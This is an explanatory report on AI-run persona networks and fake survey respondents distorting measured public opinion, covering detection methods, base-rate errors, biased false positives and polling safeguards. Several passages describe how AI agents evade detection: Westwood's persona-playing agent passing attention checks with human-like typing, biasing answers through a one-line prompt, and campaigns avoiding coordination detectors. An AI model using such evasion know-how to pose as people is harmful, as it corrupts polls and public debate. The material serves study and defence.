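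The argument about demand is convincing for a flood of articles that nobody reads, but less so for a crowd under a post that people are already reading, since they can see at a glance that there are 500 comments and that the first ten agree. The evidence on personalisation since 2023, including that from the tailored comments on Reddit, has mostly supported the sceptics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that personalising the arguments mattered much less than how developers trained and prompted the model.

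Those who expect more from current models can point to how well they now argue. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that AI changed what people did as well as what they told researchers. It is now hard to maintain that better arguments from AI have no effect on people who are listening.

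### Why one conversation is not a crowd

The hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning on both. In most persuasion experiments, participants receive the message because researchers pay them to. If only 1% of voters talk to a chatbot and it changes the minds of 10% of them, it has persuaded one voter in a thousand. Sceptics now rely mainly on the difficulty of getting people to receive the message, and the 2016 study supports their case.

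The two methods also seem to persuade in different ways. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, although the versions trained or prompted to be more persuasive also made more false claims. A chatbot has several minutes to present evidence and can answer each person's objections. The fake supporters of President Marcos in the Philippines usually had only ten words. If comments like theirs change anyone's mind, they do so because there are so many of them, and a model's debating skill hardly matters.

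Longer messages from strangers can persuade people without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which AI-written messages shifted views on an assault weapons ban, a carbon tax and parental leave. But participants read one message at a time, and nobody else replied. In a real thread, opponents reply, and one good reply might cancel the effect of messages from many personas.

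A crowd could also be more effective than these experiments suggest, because personas can stay in a community for months and become familiar. Most of the experiments described here were much shorter. One of the longer ones, *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024), ran 28 bots on Twitter for two weeks and involved 28,457 users. The bots replied to people's tweets and encouraged them to follow reputable news outlets. The effects were small and mostly confined to users who already cared about politics. GPT-2 wrote the replies, so a current model might do better, but it would still have to get people interested in news when they had been tweeting about sport.

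## Methods for detecting AI-run and coordinated accounts

The participants in these experiments were mostly guessing, but software can compare thousands of accounts and find patterns that no reader would notice. Detection tools examine the wording of posts, the behaviour of individual accounts, or the similarities between accounts. Platform security teams use these tools to remove fake accounts. Someone studying public opinion can tolerate many mistakes about individual accounts, as long as the accounts she keeps have the same mix of views as real users in general.

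### Scoring the wording

Some text detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, because language models tend to pick likelier words than people do. Both kinds combine many weak clues into a score, so they need a fair amount of text.

In a simple model, a detector's accuracy depends heavily on text length. Suppose each word provides the same small amount of evidence, independently of the rest. Over n words, the gap between typical human and machine scores grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the scores grows in proportion to √n. The gap measured in standard deviations therefore grows in proportion to √n. If the gap is 3 standard deviations for a 250-word post, it is 3 × √(10/250), or 0.6, for a ten-word comment. With bell-shaped scores and a threshold that flags 5% of human texts,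 the detector would catch about 91% of machine-written 250-word posts but only 15% of machine-written ten-word comments, and most of High Five's comments about President Marcos were that short.

Detectors also need examples of ordinary writing in each language, and they have far fewer for most languages than for English. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) describe such detectors as having limited reliability on short posts in several languages. Translation adds another difficulty because an Urdu speaker who uses a translation program to post in English produces machine-written text that states her own view.

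Pooling an account's posts did not help much in a test reported in *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), even though 25 ten-word comments contain as many words as one long post. The test combined 1,907 real Reddit accounts from six news forums with 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. The simulated accounts spread disinformation about subjects such as the war in Ukraine and joined other discussions as cover. A detector that read only the accounts' posts and comments classified 50.8% of these accounts correctly, compared with 71.3% on TwiBot-20, an older collection of Twitter accounts. A program that called every account human would have scored 65.6% on the new data.

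Language models had mixed results when asked to judge the accounts. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo was right 39% of the time with no examples and 71% of the time with five. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles*, the study of adaptive bots, a prompted model caught 62% of the bots in TwiBot-20, and 73% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Newer models may judge accounts better, but operators can also use them to run accounts.

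Text detection works much better when the investigator has plenty of text from one operator. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a simple classifier to separate posts by simulated Telegram channels from posts by the real channels they imitated. Given a simulated post and a real one, it would rank the simulated post as more machine-like 96% of the time, in both English and Russian. But a single model had written all the simulated posts under similar instructions, and the classifier had learned from labelled samples of them. Most people who read online opinion don't have such samples, though AI developers have them for their own customers.

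### Scoring the account

An account classifier uses features such as an account's age, follower count and how often it posts. Researchers train the classifier on thousands of accounts labelled as bot or human, and it learns which combinations of features indicate a bot. Botometer, a widely used classifier for Twitter, considered more than 1,000 features. When Yang and Menczer ran it on the fox8 botnet, it gave most of the accounts human-like scores. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT's release, so it had learned to recognise an older kind of bot.

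Retraining helps only partly. Qiao and colleagues trained their detectors on some of the simulated Reddit accounts and tested them on others. The best classifier that used only profile and activity data reached 77.5%, compared with 85.7% on TwiBot-20. The researchers had matched the bots' activity statistics, such as the ratio of posts to comments, to those of real users. Investigators facing a new operation would have no labelled accounts from it to train on, so they could expect worse results.

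Operators also repurpose accounts and change their habits to avoid detection. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, try to turn this against them by measuring the changes. They write an account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, with dots for long pauses. In the version that worked best on coordinated accounts, they cut the string at every long break and compare each session with the one before. One of their measures relies on file compression:

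distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the size of session x after compression, and xy is sessions x and y joined. If the sessions compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 60 bytes together, the distance is (60 − 40)/50, or 0.4. If compressing them together saves nothing, the pair takes 90 bytes and the distance is 1. An account that repeats the same routine scores close to 0.

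Real users mostly changed moderately, while some bots hardly changed and others changed abruptly. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, though campaigns could differ considerably from one another.

Ariyarathne and colleagues tested the method on 32 real influence operations on Twitter. Its F1 score averaged 0.88. F1 combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Older methods averaged 0.76 when they compared the timing of posts, 0.56 when they compared hashtags and 0.53 when they compared reposts. On the AI-run fox8 network, comparing reposts or timing scored 0.99, and the new method scored 0.94. So an AI-run network can be easier to find than one run by people, at least if its operator is careless.

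To classify each account, the researchers trained the program on all the other accounts in the same test, including the rest of that account's campaign. The average score of 0.88 therefore measures how well the program recognises one more member of a network when the others are already known. It is weaker evidence of how well the program would detect a new campaign.

### Linking accounts that act alike

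A persona can look normal until someone compares it with the operator's other personas. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to make this comparison without labelled examples. The investigator chooses a kind of action that independent people would rarely have in common, then links accounts that share such actions, giving rarer actions more weight. She keeps only the strongest links and examines the groups that remain connected. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes tools that compare reposts, links, identical or similar text, and replies to the same post.

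Suppose that 1,000 accounts discuss the wind farm, and that five of them, A to E, posted the following links.

| Link | Accounts that posted it | Weight | Posted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper article | 500 | 0.3 | A, B, D, E |
| Council notice | 100 | 1 | C, D |
| First obscure blog post | 10 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Second obscure blog post | 10 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Obscure video | 10 | 2 | E |

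The weight is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of accounts that posted the link, so a link that everyone posted would count for nothing. Let S be the sum of the squared weights of a set of links. The similarity of two accounts is then

similarity = S(links both posted) / √(S(first account's links) × S(second account's links))

A and C share the two blog posts, so their similarity is 8/√(8.09 × 9), or 0.94. D and E share only the newspaper article, so their similarity is 0.09/√(1.09 × 4.09), or 0.04. If every link had counted equally, the similarities would have been 0.67 and 0.50, and D and E would have looked almost as suspicious as A and C.

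A and B posted the same links, so their similarity is 1. B and C score 0.94, and no other pair exceeds 0.32. If the investigator keeps only connections above 0.9, one cluster of A, B and C remains. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of connections in two of their case studies and the strongest 1% in another.

Coincidence is a very poor explanation for this cluster. If accounts chose their links independently, the probability that two particular accounts both posted both blog posts would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Among the roughly 500,000 pairs that 1,000 accounts can form, we would expect 0.005 pairs to share both posts, but at least three do. The calculation shows only that the accounts are not independent. A, B and C may be neighbours whose residents' group emailed both blog posts to its members. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the clusters by hand.

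Their case studies included accounts that shared images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and accounts that reposted the same messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria. In both, they found clusters on opposing sides. They had bot scores for three of the five case studies, and in two of those most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so an account classifier alone would have missed them.

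### Campaigns that do not repeat themselves

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to paraphrase their messages with language models, and guessed that the paraphrases would still share hashtags. Antonakaki and Ioannidis have tested what happens when a campaign leaves fewer traces of any kind. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They then inserted campaigns into copies of this data, each with 5 to 20 invented channels and posts written by an open-weight model. The campaigns made fictional claims, and none of their posts appeared on Telegram.

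A detector's score here is how often it ranks a campaign channel above an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching identical text scored 1 on copied messages and between 0.36 and 0.53 on reworded ones. Matching the timing of posts scored at least 0.95 on synchronised campaigns and about 0.5 on the others. Comparing shared links scored 1 if the posts contained a link. Each method depends on a habit that the operator can easily drop.

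Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It found every campaign whose channels each made four campaign posts a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. With one campaign post a day and vaguer claims, the score was still 0.94 for reworded posts. But on average only one of the ten highest-ranked channels belonged to the campaign, since a channel that outranks 94% of 195 ordinary channels still has about 12 of them above it. When each channel also made the claim in its own style, the score fell to 0.87, and usually none of the top ten belonged to the campaign.

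A campaign whose accounts rarely post adds little to a count of posts, but it can distort a count of accounts, because a persona that posts once counts as much as a resident who posts once. The strongest of these methods fails to detect such campaigns, even though counts of accounts are most vulnerable to them.

AI agents may be less disciplined than these campaigns. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents and told ten of them to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Even when the ten did not know who their teammates were, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the other agents, and their reposts overlapped more (0.28 against 0.11). When the researchers told the ten who their teammates were, the share of their reposts that went to one another rose from 82% to 96%.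 Letting them plan together did not raise that share further (it was 94%), but it did increase the overlap in what they reposted.

This is encouraging for detection because the agents behaved in ways that coordination methods look for. Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm to vary its personas' language, but these agents did not do so on their own. However, the agents were instructed to promote, not to conceal, and Orlando and colleagues did not test any detector.

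### Scores without a reliable answer key

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers must know which accounts are fake. They rarely know this on real platforms, so they use simulated accounts or fake accounts that someone has already caught.

| Test | Fake accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Simulated | Real Reddit users, recorded earlier |
| Ariyarathne and colleagues, 32 operations | Real, removed by Twitter | Real Twitter users |
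| Ariyarathne and colleagues, fox8 | Real botnet | Real Twitter users |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis, main test | Invented channels with model-written posts | Real Telegram channels |
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis, second test | Simulated | Mostly simulated |
| Orlando and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated (no detector tested) |

Researchers know which accounts in a simulation are bots, but flaws in the simulation can raise or lower a detector's score. The best detector in the BotSim test classified 89.9% of accounts correctly, a higher share than it achieved on TwiBot-20. It used the network of replies, and because the human posts were recordings, no human ever replied to a bot. Qiao and colleagues recognised that this made the bots easier to identify. When they reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, the detector's performance fell at first.

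In the second Telegram test, the flaw made detection harder. Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed their campaigns in a simulation where a model also wrote most of the ordinary channels' posts. Comparing the meanings of posts had detected the same kind of campaign perfectly among real channels, but it scored about 0.6 in the simulation. The simulated ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so they looked coordinated too. The campaign channels also posted more cover material, which probably explains some of the drop. If people increasingly write with chatbots, real discussions may come to resemble this simulation, and detectors that compare meanings would lose some of their advantage.

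Data from real operations avoid these problems, but the labels depend on the judgement of whoever caught the accounts. Suppose a site has 200 fake accounts and its owner has found 100. A perfect detector would flag all 200, but a researcher who used the owner's list would count half of them as mistakes. A detector that found only the owner's 100 would get a perfect score. Labels from human annotators are no more reliable. Qiao and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which annotators correctly labelled fewer than 24% of a set of social spambots.

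The only real AI-run network in these tests is fox8, whose accounts were all found because they had posted ChatGPT's refusals. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a newer detector, also relies on fox8 and the BotSim accounts. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) uses four simulations. High scores on fox8 are good evidence that software can detect accounts run by careless operators, but nobody has a comparable set of accounts from careful ones.

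### When most flagged accounts are real

Even an accurate detector flags mostly real accounts if fakes are rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real accounts. It flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 real accounts, so only 27% of the 670 flagged accounts are fake.

Published tests often use similar numbers of fake and real accounts, as Ariyarathne and colleagues did for each campaign. This hides how many real accounts a method would flag where fake accounts are rare. Their precision of 0.89 would not carry over to a site where 2% of accounts are fake. If their method missed 12% of fake accounts there and wrongly flagged 12% of real ones, only about 13% of the accounts it flagged would be fake. With the same miss rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half of the flagged accounts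 to be fake, and to about 0.2% for nine in ten.

A detector's flags can be mostly right in one discussion and mostly wrong in another, depending on what share of the accounts are fake. Di Marco and colleagues used data on operations that Twitter had removed to build networks of accounts that reposted one another. One Russian network contained 7 known operation accounts out of 10,141, and a Spanish one contained 140 out of 275. These shares do not show how common fakes were on Twitter, because researchers had selected the ordinary accounts in the data. But if a detector caught 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary ones, about 1% of the accounts it flagged in the Russian network would be fake, compared with 95% in the Spanish one.

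An investigator can wrongly flag fewer real accounts by requiring two kinds of evidence. Suppose two detectors each flag 90% of fakes and 5% of real accounts. If their errors were independent, both would flag 81% of the fakes but only 0.25% of real accounts. With 2% fakes, about 87% of the accounts flagged by both would be fake. Malkamäki and colleagues recommend accumulating evidence about content, accounts and coordination instead of relying on one indicator. But errors are often related. A campaigner who posts her group's slogan at the agreed time will match other accounts in both wording and timing, so detectors based on each could both wrongly flag her.

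### Who gets flagged by mistake

Genuine movements coordinate on purpose. The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president about deaths from gun violence and called for stricter gun laws. The app wrote the messages, but its users had presumably chosen it because they agreed with them. If so, treating the accounts as one operator's would count 404 supporters of gun control as one.

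Di Marco and colleagues also used tweets about the 2019 British election, with labels for accounts that behaved unusually alike. They stress that these labels show coordination but not deception, because the data cannot establish whether an account is authentic. A journalist who reported the labelled accounts as fake would go beyond the evidence.

Text detectors risk mistaking people who write in a second language for machines. A smaller vocabulary and textbook phrases can make their sentences more predictable, which many detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. They also have more reason to ask a chatbot to correct their grammar. In a consultation on immigration rules, deleting their comments could exclude many of the people the rules affect. People who hide their identities face a similar problem. Malkamäki and colleagues point out that concealment can be both necessary and legitimate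 under repressive governments, but a dissident's new account with no photograph and few friends may look much like a persona.

Detectors can also wrongly flag channels on one political side more often than another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector to catch 80% of a campaign's channels, then checked which ordinary channels it flagged. During the war between Israel and Iran, comparing wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Comparing meanings in the hardest quiet campaign flagged no Israeli channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates mean little. Still, the detectors flagged some sides more than others, and the side flagged most depended on the method. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another were most at risk of being wrongly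 flagged.

Successful persuasion also creates false positives. In two runs of the Telegram simulation where ordinary channels could see the campaign, 15 ordinary channels began to repeat its claims in their own words. Comparing meanings flagged 11 of the 15 each time, but it also flagged more than half of all ordinary channels. If real detectors behave this way, deleting flagged accounts would remove some of the people a campaign had persuaded. In the earlier wind-farm example, where personas convinced one opponent in ten, deleting those accounts would hide part of the real rise in support from 40% to 46%.

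### What deletion does to measured opinion

Wrongly deleting hundreds of real people does not necessarily ruin a measurement. Suppose that 40% of the 9,800 real people support the wind farm and that all 200 fakes do. Measured support is then 41.2%. The table shows what happens when an observer deletes everything the detector flags, including a total of 490 real people in each case.

| Real people wrongly deleted | Measured support |
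|---|---|
| 5% of supporters and 5% of opponents | 40.1% |
| 2.5% of supporters and 6.7% of opponents | 41.2% |
| Opponents only | 42.2% |
| Supporters only | 37.0% |

If the mistakes fall equally on both sides, the result is almost exactly right, even though nearly three quarters of the deleted accounts were real. A modest imbalance cancels the benefit, and a large one leaves the observer worse off than if she had deleted nothing. With p for real support, a for the false positive rate among supporters and b for the rate among opponents, support among the real people who remain is

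p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

If a filter removes the same share of comments from each side, the split of opinion stays the same, however large that share is. Kao's filter discarded most of the genuine FCC comments, yet opposition to repealing net neutrality rules among the rest was close to the rough estimate for all genuine comments. But if a filter removed 62.5% of one side and 8% of the other, the rates that Antonakaki and Ioannidis found for Israeli channels and for Palestinian and Arab channels respectively, an even split would become 29% to 71%.

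For measuring opinion, the difference between a and b, the detector's false positive rates for the two sides, matters more than its overall accuracy. An observer could estimate both rates by running the detector on accounts known to be real, but would need at least 200 from each side to have a reasonable chance of telling 2.5% from 6.7%. Such accounts are hard to find, though some proof of personhood could help. An archive of posts from before language models is easier to obtain, but testing on it would miss false positives caused by real people now using chatbots.

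Without such a check, she can at least calculate support with and without the flagged accounts. In the table's first case, support is 40.1% with them and 41.2% without them, and a majority opposes the wind farm either way. If removing the accounts changes which side has the majority, she can't tell from the detector alone whether they were an operator's personas or one side's most organised supporters.

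## Surveys and verified participation as other ways to learn what people value

When removing suspect accounts would change which side has the majority, an observer needs evidence that doesn't depend on those accounts, such as a survey. How well a survey resists fake participants depends mostly on whether the pollster or the respondent decides who takes part.

### Surveys where the pollster chooses

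Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) explains that Pew recruits its American panel by posting invitations to addresses picked at random from a list of all US home addresses. Pew accepts no volunteers, so an operator with a thousand personas has no way to enrol them. If a country has 100 million addresses and a pollster writes to 10,000 at random, the operator would have to control 10,000 addresses to expect one invitation.

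A panel member could still have a chatbot answer the questionnaire. But each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, so a few members who do this make little difference to the results.

A probability sample protects much better against invented respondents than against missing ones, because people selected at random can still refuse to answer. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* puts the share of Americans who answer pollsters' calls and texts at 0.5% to 2%. If people who distrust institutions refuse more often than others, the sample will underrepresent distrust, which is the kind of selection error that Meng's formula describes. Pollsters reweight their samples to compensate, with mixed success. The Economist, in an article reprinted by Mint as *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*, says that such refusals contributed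 to embarrassing misses in elections where Donald Trump was a candidate.

### Surveys where respondents choose themselves

Opt-in polls are cheaper because their respondents volunteer, often through an online advertisement, and collect a small reward for each survey. The reward gives cheaters a reason to join many times. Pew Research Center calculated that five AI-run accounts that each completed 200 one-dollar surveys a day would earn $30,000 a month.

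People cheated on opt-in polls before AI could help them. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls this result almost certainly wrong. Pew then put the question to its probability panel and found very few young people who denied the Holocaust, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. Some people in the opt-in poll probably lied about being young and gave insincere answers.

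*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that in November 2024 Pew asked 11,114 opt-in respondents whether they had visited the International Space Station, served on a rare type of icebreaker, used a social network that doesn't exist or received money from an agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of these questions, which casts doubt on their answers. Removing these respondents cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%.

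But it also made the estimate of the 2024 vote slightly worse. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Trump, which had partly hidden the sample's excess of Democrats.

A survey with an open link has even less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. If only the first 32 were genuine, almost 99% of the responses were contaminated.

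### An AI respondent that passes the checks

Trap questions catch people who click without reading, but a language model reads everything. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Westwood (2025) built a program that gave OpenAI's o4-mini a random age, income, education, party and home state, with a prompt of about 500 words telling it to answer as that person. The program kept track of its earlier answers, paused as long as a human reader would, and typed letter by letter with occasional typos.

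Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. It never claimed an impossible experience such as a trip to the moon, so Pew's question about the space station probably wouldn't have caught it. Some researchers set tasks that only a machine could do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, but the program declined 97.7% of these.

Adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to bias the answers. When Westwood told the model never to answer negatively about China, the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. When he told it to favour Republicans, it chose their 2028 presidential candidate 97% of the time, up from 38%. The mix of party loyalties it reported barely changed, so weighting the sample by party would not have removed the bias.

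Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake responses, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 16 people, and its margin of error is about five points, so a careful reader would already have called it a tie. Between 55 and 97 fake responses would have pushed the false lead outside the margin of error, which is more worrying.

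These figures assume that the fakes get into the sample. Westwood himself expects surveys that draw home addresses at random to be immune.

### How many respondents are AI?

Pollsters replied that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a commercial panel undetected. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that Westwood's program never had to join a panel, build a credible history or avoid checks for devices and accounts that behave alike. They also complain that he withheld his code. Their distinction between completing a survey and staying on a panel is sound, although one of them works at Prolific, a large panel firm, and the journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply.

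Leib Litman, who co-founded the panel firm CloudResearch, thinks people are a bigger threat to online data collection than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes his research on suspicious workers at Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. His team showed them pictures of objects such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal, and 96% of the workers used the Indian names. The team then held video interviews with people who often spoke little English and took surveys for the money.

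Two studies have since tried to measure how many survey respondents are AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that one of them, which Prolific paid for, flagged as AI fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific's detector had made no mistakes on 249 test surveys. But the study used participants with good records, and Westwood objected that Prolific hasn't let outsiders test the detector.

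In the other study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report higher figures. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. One checked for unnatural typing, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. The last column below corrects for false positives in the usual way, assuming that every AI agent fails.

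| Source | Respondents | Failed a test | Corrected AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The corrected shares are rough. Prolific's 6.0% is only 12 respondents, too few to clearly distinguish it from the in-person group. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can also fail the typing test, which may be one reason these figures are so much higher than Prolific's. The test can also miss agents, and one commercial agent passed a third of the time when a human helped it. Both studies found far more suspect responses on MTurk than anywhere else, and Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

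An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed every one it attempted. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not earn money from surveys. They are surely right, but someone trying to shift a poll doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, Westwood's 97 fake responses would cost about $600, plus the price of the accounts.

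Real survey respondents use AI too. In a 2024 Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34% said they had used it to answer open-ended questions. Even if their multiple-choice answers are sincere, the reasons they write may come from the model.

Detecting AI responses works about as well in surveys as it does on social media. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that played a whole persona, though the agents' behaviour still left traces. Careless users are easier to catch. In experiments for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents that control a web browser often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer.

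### Polls without people

A probability sample helps only if the pollster actually drew one. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had no real data behind most of its polls, after the aggregator FiftyPlusOne investigated its raw data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that several other aggregators, including the New York Times, had used the firm's numbers. Two months earlier a different firm had admitted faking results in two races, according to Neal Rothschild's *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Inventing a whole poll is easier than adding fake respondents to someone else's, and readers who can't see the raw data may not notice.

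Other firms openly sell polls of simulated people, often called silicon samples. Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the early case for them in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real respondents to an American election survey and had it fill in how each would vote. The simulated votes matched the real ones closely in many groups.

Language models have done worse on harder tests. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 Americans questions that other researchers had submitted, then had GPT-5.2 answer as each respondent. The simulated share choosing an answer was wrong by an average of 14.5 percentage points overall, 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care. The error was under 4 points on a few polarised questions, such as whether capitalism works for the average American, but 30 points on whether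 people had received inadequate medical care. Verasight sells polls of real people, so it has a financial interest in this result.

A model can predict a person's view of Trump from the description "a Republican from Florida", but that description gives no clue about a bad experience in hospital. The political scientist James Bisbee told Mother Jones he had found that models reproduced the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans but not the range of views within each party (*Polling has an AI respondent problem*, 2026). A sample of model-generated answers therefore leaves out the unusual answers needed to find a value that is only starting to spread.

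Gallup is testing a richer method, which builds each simulated person from a long interview with a member of its probability panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter say the early results are close enough to justify more work, but that Gallup won't use simulations for its published population estimates.

Even a model with a perfect record on past questions would not provide fresh evidence, because its answers depend on its training data and prompt. If a scandal turns a town against wind farms tomorrow, the residents' answers will change, but the model's won't until somebody gives it new information. If that information comes from online speech, the model may also learn from personas. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network apparently publishes its articles so that models will learn from them.

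Researchers can combine a model with real interviews, and the arithmetic shows where the new information comes from. In a method described in slides from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, a researcher first has the model predict everybody's answer. She then interviews a small random sample and measures how far the model was off:

estimate = M + D

M is the model's average, and D is the average difference between the real answers and the predictions for the same people. If the model predicts 50% support for the wind farm and real support falls to 40%, M stays at 50% and the whole change comes from the interviews, which bring D to −10 points.

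The model can still make estimates from the interviews more precise. Suppose opinion is evenly split and the model guesses each yes-or-no answer correctly 80% of the time, with its errors balanced between the two sides. The difference between answer and prediction then has a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the answers alone. A hundred interviews combined with the model are therefore as precise as 125 without it, so the model usefully reduces the number of interviews needed but is far from replacing them.

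### Slower and costlier evidence

Several older ways of learning what people value require time or money for each participant. This requirement deters persona operators, but it also keeps some real people from taking part.

| Channel | What it reveals about values | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | What people conclude after hearing evidence and arguing about it | People who can't spare several weekends |
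| In-person interview | People's reasons, in their own words | People who won't talk to a stranger, or won't admit an unpopular view |
| Secret ballot | Which option people prefer when the result binds them | Non-citizens, children and people who don't vote |
| Purchase | What people will give up to get something | People without the money, and values that no product serves |
| Turnout at a hearing | How strongly people feel | People at work, carers and people with mild views |

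A citizens' assembly usually picks its members at random, which gives it much of the protection against fake participants that a probability sample has. In 2017, 64% of voting members in Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing early abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66% of voters chose to repeal the country's constitutional ban. The two questions were not identical, and the assembly's report influenced the debate before the referendum, so the similar results are weaker evidence than they seem that the assembly reflected public opinion. An assembly also shows what people think after weeks of study, which may differ from what the rest of the public thinks now.

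Votes and purchases can conflict. In 2008, about 63% of California voters supported giving farm animals, including hens, more space, while most shoppers bought cheaper eggs from caged hens. Treating the purchases as the voters' real values would be a mistake, because a shopper who buys the more expensive eggs changes almost nothing, while a voter helps decide what every farm must do. Purchases also give rich people more weight than poor people.

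Public hearings can give a badly skewed picture of local opinion even though the speakers are real, identifiable people. Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and reported in *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019) that only about 15% of speakers supported the housing under discussion. Yet a majority of voters in those places had backed a state affordable-housing law in a 2010 referendum. Some people who favour affordable housing will oppose a particular building next door, but the speakers were also older and more likely to own their homes than other residents.

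People can be paid to attend hearings too. In 2018, the local news site The Lens revealed that actors had received about $60 each to attend meetings in New Orleans the previous year and show support for a gas power plant. That is more than 100 times the 49 cents per comment that broadband companies had paid for fake comments to the FCC. People can also recognise actors, and reporters can interview them. Participation that is more expensive to fake is harder to fake on a large scale, but filling a 40-person hearing doesn't require many actors.

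### Limiting each person to one voice

An election counts each person once because officials keep a register of voters. Most websites have no such register, so one operator can open accounts posing as many different people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, which John Douceur analysed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

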